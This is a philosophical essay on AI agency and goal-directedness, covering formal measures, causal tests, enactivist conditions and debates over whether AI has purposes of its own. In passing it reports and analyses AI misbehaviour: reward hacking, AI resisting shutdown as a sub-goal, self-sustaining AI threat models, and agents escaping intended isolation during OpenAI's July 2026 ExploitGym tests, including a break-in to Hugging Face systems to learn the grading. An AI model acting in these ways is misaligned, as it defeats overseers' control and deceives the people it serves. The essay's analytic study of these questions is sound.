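MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's standard into a number. They compare two ways of guessing what a system will do. One is to assume that it picks among its options at random. The other is to assume that it is pursuing some particular goal, with more or less skill. The more the second guess improves on the first, the more goal-directed the system is. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

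MEG(π, U) = max Eπ [ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". The system's policy, π, gives the probability of each choice d in each situation s. U is the supposed goal, written as a score for outcomes, and n is the number of options. The model m describes how something pursuing U would behave, so log m(d | s) is high when something pursuing U would probably have made the same choice as the system. The equivalent value for random guessing is log(1/n). The formula adds up the difference between these two values over all the decisions in a task, then averages the total (E) over the system's actual behaviour.

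The "max" allows for agents that aren't very good at getting what they want. For each level of success, the researchers take the policy that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the system, so a clumsy agent can still score above zero.

Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor can go left or right, and there is cheese at one end. With logarithms to base 2, the score comes out in bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log₂ 1 − log₂ ½, which is 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese nine times in ten, the best model also gives the cheese a probability of 0.9, and the score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If it goes there half the time, the score is 0. (The paper uses natural logarithms, on which a mouse that gets it right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 out of a possible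 0.69.)

A single two-way choice can score at most one bit. Ten such choices in a row, all correct, would score 10 bits, because they are much harder to get right by luck. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as an amount of evidence. In one of their simulations, a program had to cross a grid to a target without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target, the program's score for reaching it fell, because more of the possible routes would have got there anyway.

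A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its movement is far from random. The researchers point out that anyone who prefers to can give this score a minus sign.

A more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose which outcomes to test. If the outcomes are the system's own actions, anything that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score, because one can invent the goal of responding that way. The researchers therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. It makes more sense to test the text's effects, such as whether a program runs or a traveller gets her flight.

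The measure also can't distinguish goals from sub-goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. If an AI agent could help with a task only by keeping itself running, it would score at least as high for staying in operation as for the task. Testing Harari's claim that some systems have a will to survive therefore requires a different kind of test.

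### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be no bigger if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, even though an observer could say that it is doing an excellent job of stopping the water. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is different, because it would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

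"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse reaches the square it aims for 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time if it aims right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30 per cent if it aims left. If the experimenters alter the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, aiming left becomes the better choice. The mouse passes the test if it starts to aim left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change. If it keeps aiming right, it fails, because it was only following a habit.

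Experimenters can use the same method to tell a goal from a sub-goal. They break the connection between the intermediate step and the final outcome, then see whether the system still responds to changes in the step. They could use this test to check whether a system that resists being switched off does so only to finish its task.

A thermostat fails the causal test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on whenever the room gets cold, making the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. They say simple devices get much of their goal-directedness from whoever or whatever made them, which is also what defenders of the tool view believe about thermostats.

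A chess program may pass or fail, depending on how it works. Suppose the rules change so that rooks move diagonally. A program with the old rules in its code will keep following them, and fail. One that learned by playing millions of games will change its play only if someone trains it again, so on this definition the training process is an agent but the finished program isn't. A third kind might read the rules from a file and work out its moves from them. It would adapt as soon as someone edited the file, and would pass if the edit counts as telling it about the change rather than rebuilding it.

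An AI agent that writes code passes more easily. Suppose the command it uses to save its work starts deleting files instead. A competent coding agent will notice that a file is missing and look for another way to save. Kenton and colleagues remark that people are easy to test because experimenters can explain to them in words what has changed. Experimenters can now do this with language models as well.

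In 2022 the researchers thought that a trained policy generally wouldn't count as an agent, since it is frozen after training. A language model's weights are frozen too, but the running system still adapts through its growing text. One could object that the rule for producing the next output from that text never changes, just like the rule of Ashby's counter. So a language model will look like an agent to someone who considers the whole running system, but not to someone who considers only the weights.

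The causal test also bears on Harari's claim about Facebook. Some researchers had proposed rewarding recommendation software for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that the software would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not work. If developers build the model from past clicks, a change in how people react to what they see will change the predictions, and the software will change its recommendations. It will then be influencing people in a goal-directed way. Facebook's software in Myanmar probably passes the test for similar reasons, if we count the process that kept updating it as part of the software. If people had turned away from hateful videos, it would have learned to recommend something else. So Harari has some justification for calling it an extremely primitive agent, though its goal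 came from Facebook.

The procedure makes one mistake that its inventors admit. When they tried it on a robot that infers what a person wants from her actions and helps her get it, the procedure counted the robot and the person as a single agent because they have the same goal. By the same logic, it would count the woman going to Lisbon and the software that booked her trip as one agent, though some philosophers would say that this is closer to the truth than counting them as two.

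### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed a test that is easier to meet. They wanted a notion of agency that would cover software, animals and organisations without anyone first having to settle whether these have minds. Their agent has to be:

- interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
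- autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Ashby would have said that no machine can do the last of these. Floridi and Sanders avoid the problem by applying all three criteria at a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to look at. For example, Ashby's counter qualifies as adaptable for an observer who sees only its numbers, but not for one who can read its program.

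Nearly twenty years later, Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applied the idea to ChatGPT. He argued that language models don't think, reason or understand anything, but that they act successfully and can learn to do better. A wave also affects the world, but it can't learn to do so more successfully. With these models, he wrote, "We have liberated agency from intelligence." He has kept to this view since. Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, suggests asking what kind of agents these systems are instead of debating whether they really think.

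Floridi therefore disagrees with both Harari, who credits AI with intelligence but not consciousness, and Margaryan, who denies that it is an agent. He thinks AI is an agent without intelligence. The evidence he gave in 2023 is now dated, since it included trouble with simple mathematics and with a riddle about somebody's mother's only daughter. He could give up these examples and keep his thesis, because he already held that a system can succeed without understanding. But if no success would count as evidence of understanding, it is hard to see what could show that he was wrong.

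Maud van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad to explain anything. Floridi and Sanders start by defining an agent as anything that affects its surroundings, and they accept that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier would reserve the word for things that have some control over what they do. Her objection is right about the opening definition but weaker against the three criteria, because those exclude earthquakes, which don't learn.

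Van Lier also argues that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user, who has to write a sensible prompt and judge the result. Any agent would then be the pair of them, which does have intelligence. This was a good description of how people used ChatGPT in 2023, but it fits less well when a person makes one request and an AI agent works on it for hours, checking its own results.

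### The octopus's tentacle

In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Giacomo Figà-Talamanca argues that the three criteria aren't enough for agency, because an octopus's tentacle is interactive, autonomous and adaptable but isn't an agent. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. When a tentacle fetches food, its own nerves, rather than the brain, determine where it bends. It can tell food from other things by touch and taste, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being cut off. It also seems to store movement patterns that the octopus has learned.

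His reason is that the tentacle's movements make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing. A tentacle that brings a crab to the mouth is fetching, but an observer might call the same movement twitching if the tentacle were severed. He thinks this also applies to AI. A self-driving car's software is "driving" only because somebody wants to go somewhere, and apart from that person it is just processing information about routes.

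In reply, Floridi and Sanders could question whether the tentacle is adaptable, since the evidence that it learns its movement patterns from experience is indirect, and the brain stores what the octopus learns about objects. Or they could accept that the tentacle is an agent at a level of abstraction that leaves out the rest of the animal. Some researchers already regard the tentacle as a separate cognitive system, which makes this second reply less strange.

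Figà-Talamanca considers the objection that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of running the ship. He answers that we can still understand what a single sailor is trying to do, but can't say the same of a compass or an AI system. I doubt that this is true of AI agents now. If a coding agent ran a test, changed a line and ran the test again until it passed, a programmer who read the full record of its actions, without the user's request, would have little trouble seeing that it was fixing a bug.

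Another of his arguments is harder to answer. He says an agent needs "functional unity", meaning that it both generates its goals and pursues them. The tentacle pursues goals but gets them from the octopus, and AI systems get theirs from programmers and users. The programmer example doesn't answer this argument, since it shows only that the agent had a goal. But this requirement is about where goals come from, so it is no longer a test of behaviour alone.

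### Whether agency depends on the frame

Dennett's standard, the causal test and Floridi's criteria all leave something for the observer to choose. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from four conditions that many accounts of agency share, and claim that applying any of them requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

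Abel and colleagues conclude that something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices about its boundary, the source of its actions, its goal and what counts as adapting. An agent needs a boundary, but the boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick could include the stick or leave it out. An agent must be the source of its actions, unlike a wall hit by a wrecking ball, but whether a causal model contains such a source depends on the variables the modeller included, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. It must have a goal, but one can find a goal for anything, and even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be aiming for 20 degrees. It must also adapt, but a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs can count as adapting or as staying the same.

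Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. Even if the argument is correct, some verdicts can still be better than others. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both speeds are facts, and the second is the one to use when judging how dangerous it would be to jump off. Which frame to use for an AI system likewise depends on what one wants to know. An engineer deciding what a coding agent may do without permission should draw the boundary around the running system, since that is what could delete files. Abel and colleagues suggest that people might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which is close to Dennett's criterion.

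Frames explain part of the disagreement over Harari's claim. Someone who draws the boundary around the woman and her software together will find one agent, who used a tool to book a holiday, while someone who draws it around the software alone will find something that pursued a goal. Neither has the facts wrong. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) adds, from a sociological angle, that whether something counts as an agent can vary with the observer and the social setting, and that companies may have an interest in the answer.

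### Kinds and degrees of agency

If agency has several parts, a system can have some of them without the rest. Dung therefore replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile on five dimensions. The last column of the table applies his scheme to an AI agent that writes code.

| Dimension | What it involves | Dung's examples | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for certain states despite disturbances | All living things, chess programs | Revises its code until the tests pass |
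| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted, learning about the world | All animals, game-playing programs that learn | Needs a request, then carries on by itself |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | All animals, some robots | Changes files and runs programs |
| Planning | Having learned that one thing helps to get another | Scrub jays, reinforcement-learning systems | Splits a job into steps |
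| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans, perhaps some intelligent animals | In dispute |

Each dimension has higher and lower levels. A bacterium that swims away from poison has goals in the minimal sense. At a higher level, a creature represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses this to decide what to do. A highly autonomous system can acquire new goals that no designer gave it, as cats do. Dung thinks a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether something less demanding would also be enough.

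The dimensions don't add up to a single score. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has very little efficacy but is otherwise as much an agent as anyone. When Dung wrote the paper, ChatGPT did nothing until someone typed a prompt, and it could only produce text, so he rated it low on both autonomy and efficacy. Developers have since increased both, largely by adding software tools and running the model in a loop. These changes don't settle whether the system acts for reasons, the dimension most philosophers have in mind when they deny that AI is an agent.

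In a 2026 proposal, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rate AI systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and argue that different profiles call for different kinds of oversight. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes their scheme and adds another that sorts agency by type instead of amount. An agent may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which makes eight combinations. A company, for example, is a collective, legal, non-human agent. Fourie wants to allow an AI system to be treated as a legal agent without supposing that it is a moral one. A system's place in Fourie's scheme can't be determined from its behaviour, since a company is a legal agent because the law makes it one.

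### Applying the tests to the AI systems of 2026

In 2026 the philosopher Raphaël Millière defended talking about an AI system's goals when doing so yields testable predictions. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, complains that the industry reads intentions into whatever its models do. One of the article's examples is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Coxon believed this was part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded.

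Millière's condition suggests a way to check such a claim. If a model breaks into a computer to find out how it will be graded, it should have much less reason to do so when the testers give it the grading scheme at the start. If it breaks in just as often, the description was wrong or at least incomplete. A description that would fit whatever the model did is no better than saying that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Salvaggio's complaint is fair against descriptions like that, but it isn't a reason to reject descriptions that pass a test they could have failed.

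By these standards, a capable coding agent of late 2026 is an agent in the basic sense. The easiest way to predict its actions is to find out what someone asked it to do. It adapts when its actions start to have different effects, and it meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria at the level where users interact with it. Anyone who says it is only a tool has to explain what more an agent needs. The case is weaker for the trained model by itself, which does nothing until someone runs it.

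It is harder to say which goal the agent has. A coding agent that always gets its program to pass the tests might be trying to write a program that works or just one that passes. Ordinary use won't show which, because the same programs do both unless a test is faulty. MacDermott and colleagues think that researchers may eventually identify goals better by studying what happens inside the network than by watching what it does. Even then, the goal they find might come from outside the agent rather than being its own. Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that this is true of all the purposes of today's AI agents.

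## Tests that require purposes of the system's own

A bacterium that swims towards sugar absorbs it and lives a little longer, whereas a coding agent gains nothing by fixing a bug. Some philosophers think this difference matters more than any similarity in how the two behave. In their view, the bacterium has a purpose of its own, while the coding agent has only a derived goal, one that someone gave it or built into it.

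*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) compares AI systems to beds. A bed is for sleeping on because people make and use beds for that, and the paper argues that an AI system's goals come from outside in the same way. Unlike a bed, though, an AI system can change its approach to reach a goal, for example by looking for another airport when a flight sells out. The comparison therefore needs an account of what would make a purpose a system's own.

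### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed one such test in *Defining Agency* (2009). They are enactivists, who explain minds by the way living things maintain themselves and interact with their surroundings. They objected that definitions of "agent" in robotics and AI relied on words like "action" and "goal", which needed explaining just as much. The definitions shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They drew three conditions for agency from this idea.

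The first is individuality, which means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, but a cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to say where it began and ended, that observer would need another, and so on for ever.

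Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what happens between it and its surroundings. This is hard to pin down. The source can't just be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is doing something although the wind does most of the work. Nor is it easy to find by measuring which side influences the other more. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in nearly the same way, but only the diver is acting. The paper's solution is that an agent changes the terms of the interaction:

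dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. Q stands for the conditions that govern how they affect each other, such as whether the diver is standing on rock. The first two equations treat the agent and environment alike, since the change in each depends on the state of both. The third applies only during a period T, when the agent's state changes some of these conditions, p. The diver changes them by pushing off from the rock, and then falls under gravity.

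The last condition, normativity, is that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A bacterium can fail, because it will fall apart unless it keeps finding food, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. The three conditions sort some awkward cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
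|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten is an agent at other times, but here its mother is doing the acting.

Barandiaran and colleagues also allow norms that don't concern survival, including psychological and cultural ones. These may come from other people, as long as the individual adopts them and is affected by success or failure in meeting them. Their account can therefore cover someone on hunger strike, who acts against the body's needs to remain true to a cause. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from the first self-sustaining cells to human autonomy.

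### Why language models fail the conditions

Fifteen years after the definition appeared, Barandiaran and Almendros applied it to language models in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They concede that the models easily count as minds on a rival view, which defines a mind as anything that draws inferences from representations of the world. But they think the models fail two of the enactive definition's three conditions outright and meet the third only in part.

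A language model lacks individuality because people make it and keep it running. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text, the network that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

A language model lacks normativity because nothing is at stake for it. Developers chose the measure of error used to train it, and giving bad answers doesn't threaten its existence. Barandiaran and Almendros saw a symptom of this in models that could often identify an error in their own answer when asked, but otherwise continued without acknowledging it.

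The verdict on asymmetry is mixed. A prompt starts the model, which then moves to its next output like a ball rolling downhill. But each output becomes part of the next input, so a model with notes, plans and software tools can partly escape this fixed course by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

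Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", which can hold up its end of a conversation without having any aims in it, and a "library-that-talks", rather than a mere tool. Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from. Later training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. They think Floridi's description of AI as agency without intelligence is backwards, because they see in AI the collective intelligence of everyone who wrote the training text, without agency.

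They also think these systems can blend into a person's agency in a way a notebook can't. When a program completes a sentence much as the writer was about to, she may accept the words as hers although she didn't write them. They call this "midtended" agency because the intention forms somewhere between the writer and the machine.

### What still holds for the agents of 2026

Some of the evidence is out of date. The paper's latest version dates from 2025, when AI agents still did far worse than people on tests of long tasks. According to the paper, it was too early to say whether such systems could even behave as if they were agents. Its hypothetical example was a system that bakes a cake with 98 per cent accuracy and leaves a mixture of eggshells, flour and salt in the fridge.

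Coding agents now run their own tests and find and correct their mistakes without a person pointing them out. If an error message counts as a prompt, so does the smell of burning that alerts a cook. The running system also comes much closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. When it installs a program it will need later or leaves itself a note about what went wrong, it changes the conditions under which it will work, as the diver does by jumping.

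The other two findings still hold. People keep the system running, and if the tests never pass, the user is worse off but the agent isn't. *A Matter of Time* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about today's machines in general, finding that their repair, goals and meanings are "predominantly externally anchored".

Companies keep popular models in service and withdraw unpopular ones, so a model that pleases its users helps to keep itself in existence. The same is true of a car that sells well, so this is not enough to meet the normativity condition. The model would have to adjust what it does in response to the threat of withdrawal, and for reasons beyond the task at hand.

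### Unity of purpose

Shea has two arguments about AI agency, and only the later one is about where purposes come from. The earlier one, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025), is that a system is more of an agent the better its goals fit together.

Suppose the AI agent booking the weekend in Lisbon pays 50 euros extra for a flight that saves an hour, then saves 10 euros by choosing a hotel an hour further from the centre. Each choice serves one of the traveller's goals, but together they cost her 40 euros and save no time. Shea gives a human example: he wants to eat a lot at a buffet, but he also wants his friends to think well of him. If he weighed these goals differently from one minute to the next, he would keep undoing his own progress, however cleverly he pursued each one.

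Dennett's view already rules out systems that constantly undermine themselves, because attributing goals to them wouldn't help predict their behaviour. Other philosophers are realists about goals, and look for states inside the system that represent outcomes and guide its calculations. A system can have two such states even if nothing reconciles them. A realist could therefore count a system as an agent because it represents goals and works out how to reach them, even if it never reaches them. Shea argues that realists should also require mechanisms that keep a system's goals in a fairly stable balance.

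He treats coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent too. He also thinks more sophisticated systems need it more, because a system with more goals and more ways of pursuing them has more chances to undermine its own goals. Engineers who want to build agents will have to supply this coherence through design or training.

This addition is sensible, and it helps with the old problem of identifying the agent. A running system can keep one plan and one budget throughout a job. The trained model behind it has much less unity, since it may be bidding for the same hotel room on behalf of two different travellers. But unity doesn't make a purpose the system's own, because an AI agent could balance its user's goals perfectly without having any goals of its own.

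### Purposes imposed from outside

In his later argument, published in *Mind & Language* in November 2026, Shea accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he thinks these purposes are of a fundamentally different kind from those of living things, because they are imposed from outside. He says this is true even of an AI system that starts to pursue goals its developers never wanted.

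A system can fail to serve its maker's purpose without having a purpose of its own. If someone sets an alarm clock for four in the morning by mistake, it will ring when nobody wants it to, but the clock has no purpose of its own in ringing then. So bad training alone doesn't make an AI system like Harari's mercenaries, who wanted Britain for themselves.

The word "imposed" still fits some cases poorly. For example, nobody chose the hostility to humanity that models showed in the emergent-misalignment experiments. If the models had turned that hostility into a goal, the goal would have been imposed only in the sense that a process outside them produced it, and people's goals may be imposed in that sense too.

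### Sub-goals and human aims

The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) that mental states are always about something, and that picking out what they are about is a task done for a goal. Whether AI has a mind therefore depends on whether it has goals of its own. A thermostat regulates the temperature without having that goal, and a book refers to things without trying to.

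Cochrane accepts that AI agents come up with complicated sub-goals that nobody expected, but he calls these "literally meaningless" apart from the human aims they serve. A footballer's sub-goal of running past a defender makes sense only because he wants to score, and scoring makes sense only as part of playing football.

The example shows that a sub-goal needs a larger goal, but not that the larger goal must start with the player. Other people invented football, a manager picked the tactics, and the player may be playing only for the money. Cochrane can answer that the player at least cares about the money, whereas the AI agent cares about nothing. This is a good answer, but it moves the argument from who set the goal to whether the system cares about anything, and he needs a separate reason to think that AI doesn't.

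"Meaningless" also doesn't mean harmless. If the woman decides not to go to Lisbon and forgets to tell her AI agent, it may keep looking for flights and pay for one, even though no human wants the trip any more.

### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026), an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that only something that can make commitments can be morally responsible for what it does. It must be able to take an action as its own, and later stand by it or disown it. It can do this only if its states mean something to it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because the reading means something only to the people who use it.

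Keshet puts language models in the same class as the thermometer. He argues that picking words partly at random makes a model's answers vary but does not make the model their author. He says much the same about reasoning models that compare several solutions, since they choose one by its likelihood, its consistency or an outside score, without recognising anything as a reason.

He is plainly right about randomness. If sampling were choosing, dice would choose.

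The rest of Keshet's case depends on the idea that a statistical process can't involve reasons. Barandiaran and Almendros criticise this idea even though they share his view that language models aren't agents. They point out that people are also made of dumb probabilistic processes, and that what matters is how the processes are organised. Keshet also allows that physical processes may produce intrinsic meaning, so describing the steps of a model's calculation can't be enough to rule out intrinsic meaning.

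His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn to predict human text and sample only afterwards. This is true of pre-training but not of reinforcement learning, which trains the model on answers it has sampled. Success at tasks, as well as the statistics of language, has therefore shaped what the model does, although this doesn't make sampling a form of choosing.

In one of Keshet's examples, a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and an excuse for breaking a promise in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Such a model lacks the coherence Shea asks for. This is a defect, but better training might reduce it, and many people have it too.

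Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, his conclusion doesn't affect the more basic kind of agency. A cat that knocks a glass off a table isn't morally responsible for breaking it, but the cat is still an agent.

### The reply from evolution

An obvious reply to all these arguments is that evolution gave people their goals. People like sugar because their ancestors who liked it tended to leave more descendants, and they didn't choose to like it. If a goal that comes from an outside process can't be one's own, then a person's desire for sugar isn't their own either.

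Cochrane can resist the simplest version of this reply, because he requires only that an agent's goals not come from humans, and evolution isn't human. But people bred sheepdogs to herd for the benefit of farmers. The dog's urge comes from humans in much the same way as a coding agent's goal does, yet it would be strange to deny that the dog wants to chase the sheep. So the reply defeats the part of his argument about who supplied the goal, but it doesn't answer his claim that agents must care about something.

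This argument fails against Barandiaran and colleagues, because they already allow that norms can come from outside the system. They ask what depends on a norm now. Evolution explains why people get hungry, but hunger matters to a person because someone who never eats will die.

Keshet's argument avoids this objection for a different reason. He argues that a model's words have meaning only because people interpret them, and evolution doesn't interpret anyone's thoughts.

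The reply probably doesn't refute Shea either. He says that natural purposes arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", so his claim is also about how purposes and behaviour support each other, not just about who or what came first. But reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever led to success, so he can't rely on selection alone to separate animals from machines. The difference he needs is presumably that an animal's success helps keep it alive, while a model's success in training only adjusts its weights to improve a score that someone else chose.

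The reply also raises doubt about whether the bacterium is an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that single-celled organisms maintain themselves but aren't agents, because their reactions depend on the dispositions of their kind and not on what each has learned. In their view, some things must be "up to" an agent. A cat is an agent because it is up to the cat whether it scratches the couch, though not whether it sheds hair. What a cat does also reflects its own history, as well as its abilities and surroundings.

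They concluded that the language models of 2024 weren't agents yet, but that adding the right kinds of memory and tools might produce one. An AI agent that changes its tactics because of its own notes on last week's failures would do better than the bacterium at learning from experience, which is one part of this test. The bacterium does better at self-maintenance, so which of the two looks more like an agent depends on which ability counts for more.

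### Whether a goal's origin changes what it does

Another reply is that where a goal came from may not matter. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on how the law could identify AI agents and assign liability for them, defines agents as systems whose complex behavior tends to bring about particular outcomes. It uses "wants" to mean only that an AI behaves in this way. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company suffers the same loss whether the goal was the agent's own or derived from someone else's.

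This reply works well against anyone who infers "it won't do anything we didn't ask for" from "it has no purposes of its own". None of the authors here quite says that, and Shea explicitly allows for AI systems with unwanted goals. The reply doesn't refute him, because he thinks whether a system has purposes of its own matters for the ethics of AI and the welfare of AI systems, as well as for how society should plan. It doesn't answer Keshet either, because when two people do the same damage, it's possible that only one of them is to blame.

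The origin of a system's goals may also eventually show in its behaviour. A coding agent normally stops when the tests pass, whereas a bacterium has no point at which it is finished, because it will always need more food. A system whose goals arose from its own upkeep should keep pursuing them even when it has no task.

### Whether the tests assume their conclusion

The enactive conditions may also look rigged against machines. Barandiaran and his co-authors start from the ordinary idea of a system that does something by itself according to goals. They then require the goals to depend on the system's own organisation, which the ordinary idea does not. This requirement is the main reason their conditions exclude machines, and someone who had started from a chess program instead of a cell might never have thought of it.

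The definition is presented as a proposal that may need revising, and the argument about the endless series of observers is meant to support it independently. But that argument shows only that some agents must mark themselves off without help. A robot's boundary could come from the people who built it, as long as theirs doesn't come from anyone else. *A Matter of Time* gives a better reason for the requirement. If every stable system counted as an agent, the word would no longer separate norms that a system generates from goals that someone assigns to it. That is a good reason to keep the distinction, but not necessarily to reserve the word "agent" for systems that generate their own norms.

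The charge of circularity is therefore partly justified against the enactivists, and more so against Cochrane. He says that AI is unlikely to care about anything independently because its activity isn't connected to life in the way minds are. This assumes that caring requires such a connection, which his opponents doubt. The charge mostly doesn't apply to Shea, because he grants that AI agents have purposes and argues only about what kind they are.

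Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* points out that the enactive conditions also don't mention life. It argues that the enactive approach can be used to show that systems containing people, such as groups or a person together with a machine, are agents in their own right.

### How a machine could come to have purposes of its own

Shea rejects the idea that only organisms could have their own purposes. He thinks that AI systems could begin to develop such purposes without being alive, and that there are already "tiny hints" of this. But they lack the mutual support between purposes and goal-directed behaviour that he finds in nature.

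Under the enactive definition, such a system might be a program that rents its own servers with money it earns from odd jobs, and that stops running if it earns too little. If it learned to turn down badly paid work and save money, its behaviour would be helping to keep it running. Its first instructions might still have come from a developer, but the sheepdog example suggests that this needn't matter.

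Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks that something like this could happen without much intelligence. Bacteria process energy to maintain themselves, whereas viruses are inert outside a cell, and he takes this to be the difference between agents and mere carriers of information. A machine that fuelled itself and built its own replacements could spread and do a great deal of harm, as zebra mussels do. He wants engineering standards that stop machines from drawing energy directly from their surroundings, and audits that look for unexplained energy use on computer networks. He also suggests that such agents may already live on the internet, but offers no evidence. His proposed ban would not cover the program with the rented servers, which pays for its electricity.

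Shea thinks that understanding how AI could come to have purposes of its own gives people the chance to avoid building it that way, and to make AI an ever more powerful tool while living things remain the only source of purposes. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of real agency may be a safety feature. They write that a system that could create its own norms might adopt its users' aims as its own, but would also be "open to revolt".

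## Whether AI systems pursue ends people did not give them

People who say that an AI system has "its own ends" may mean any of four things. The AI agent that booked the weekend in Lisbon can illustrate all four.

| What people may mean | What it would look like in the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|
| An unforeseen means to an assigned goal | The agent picks a flight at five in the morning because nothing else keeps the trip under 600 euros |
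| Reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for | The booking company counts confirmation messages, so the agent sends one without booking anything |
| A lasting goal that training instilled and nobody intended | After long training on such counts, the agent tries to please whatever is scoring it, in this task and every other |
| A goal the system sets for itself | The agent begins saving part of each customer's budget to rent a server, though neither its instructions nor its training favoured this |

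A clearer instruction would prevent the early flight, and a better count would prevent the false confirmation. Neither would reliably remove a lasting goal, because the agent would still have it in the next task. In the emergent-misalignment experiments, training instilled something nobody intended that led to hostile answers, although those answers hardly amounted to a goal. Shea thinks training imposes a goal even when nobody wanted it, so he would count only a goal the system set for itself as its own purpose.

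### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each AI agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. Each agent was instructed to use only that flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength, but it intended each agent to have no access to the internet or to other agents.

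METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 records of what the agents did and what they wrote while reasoning.

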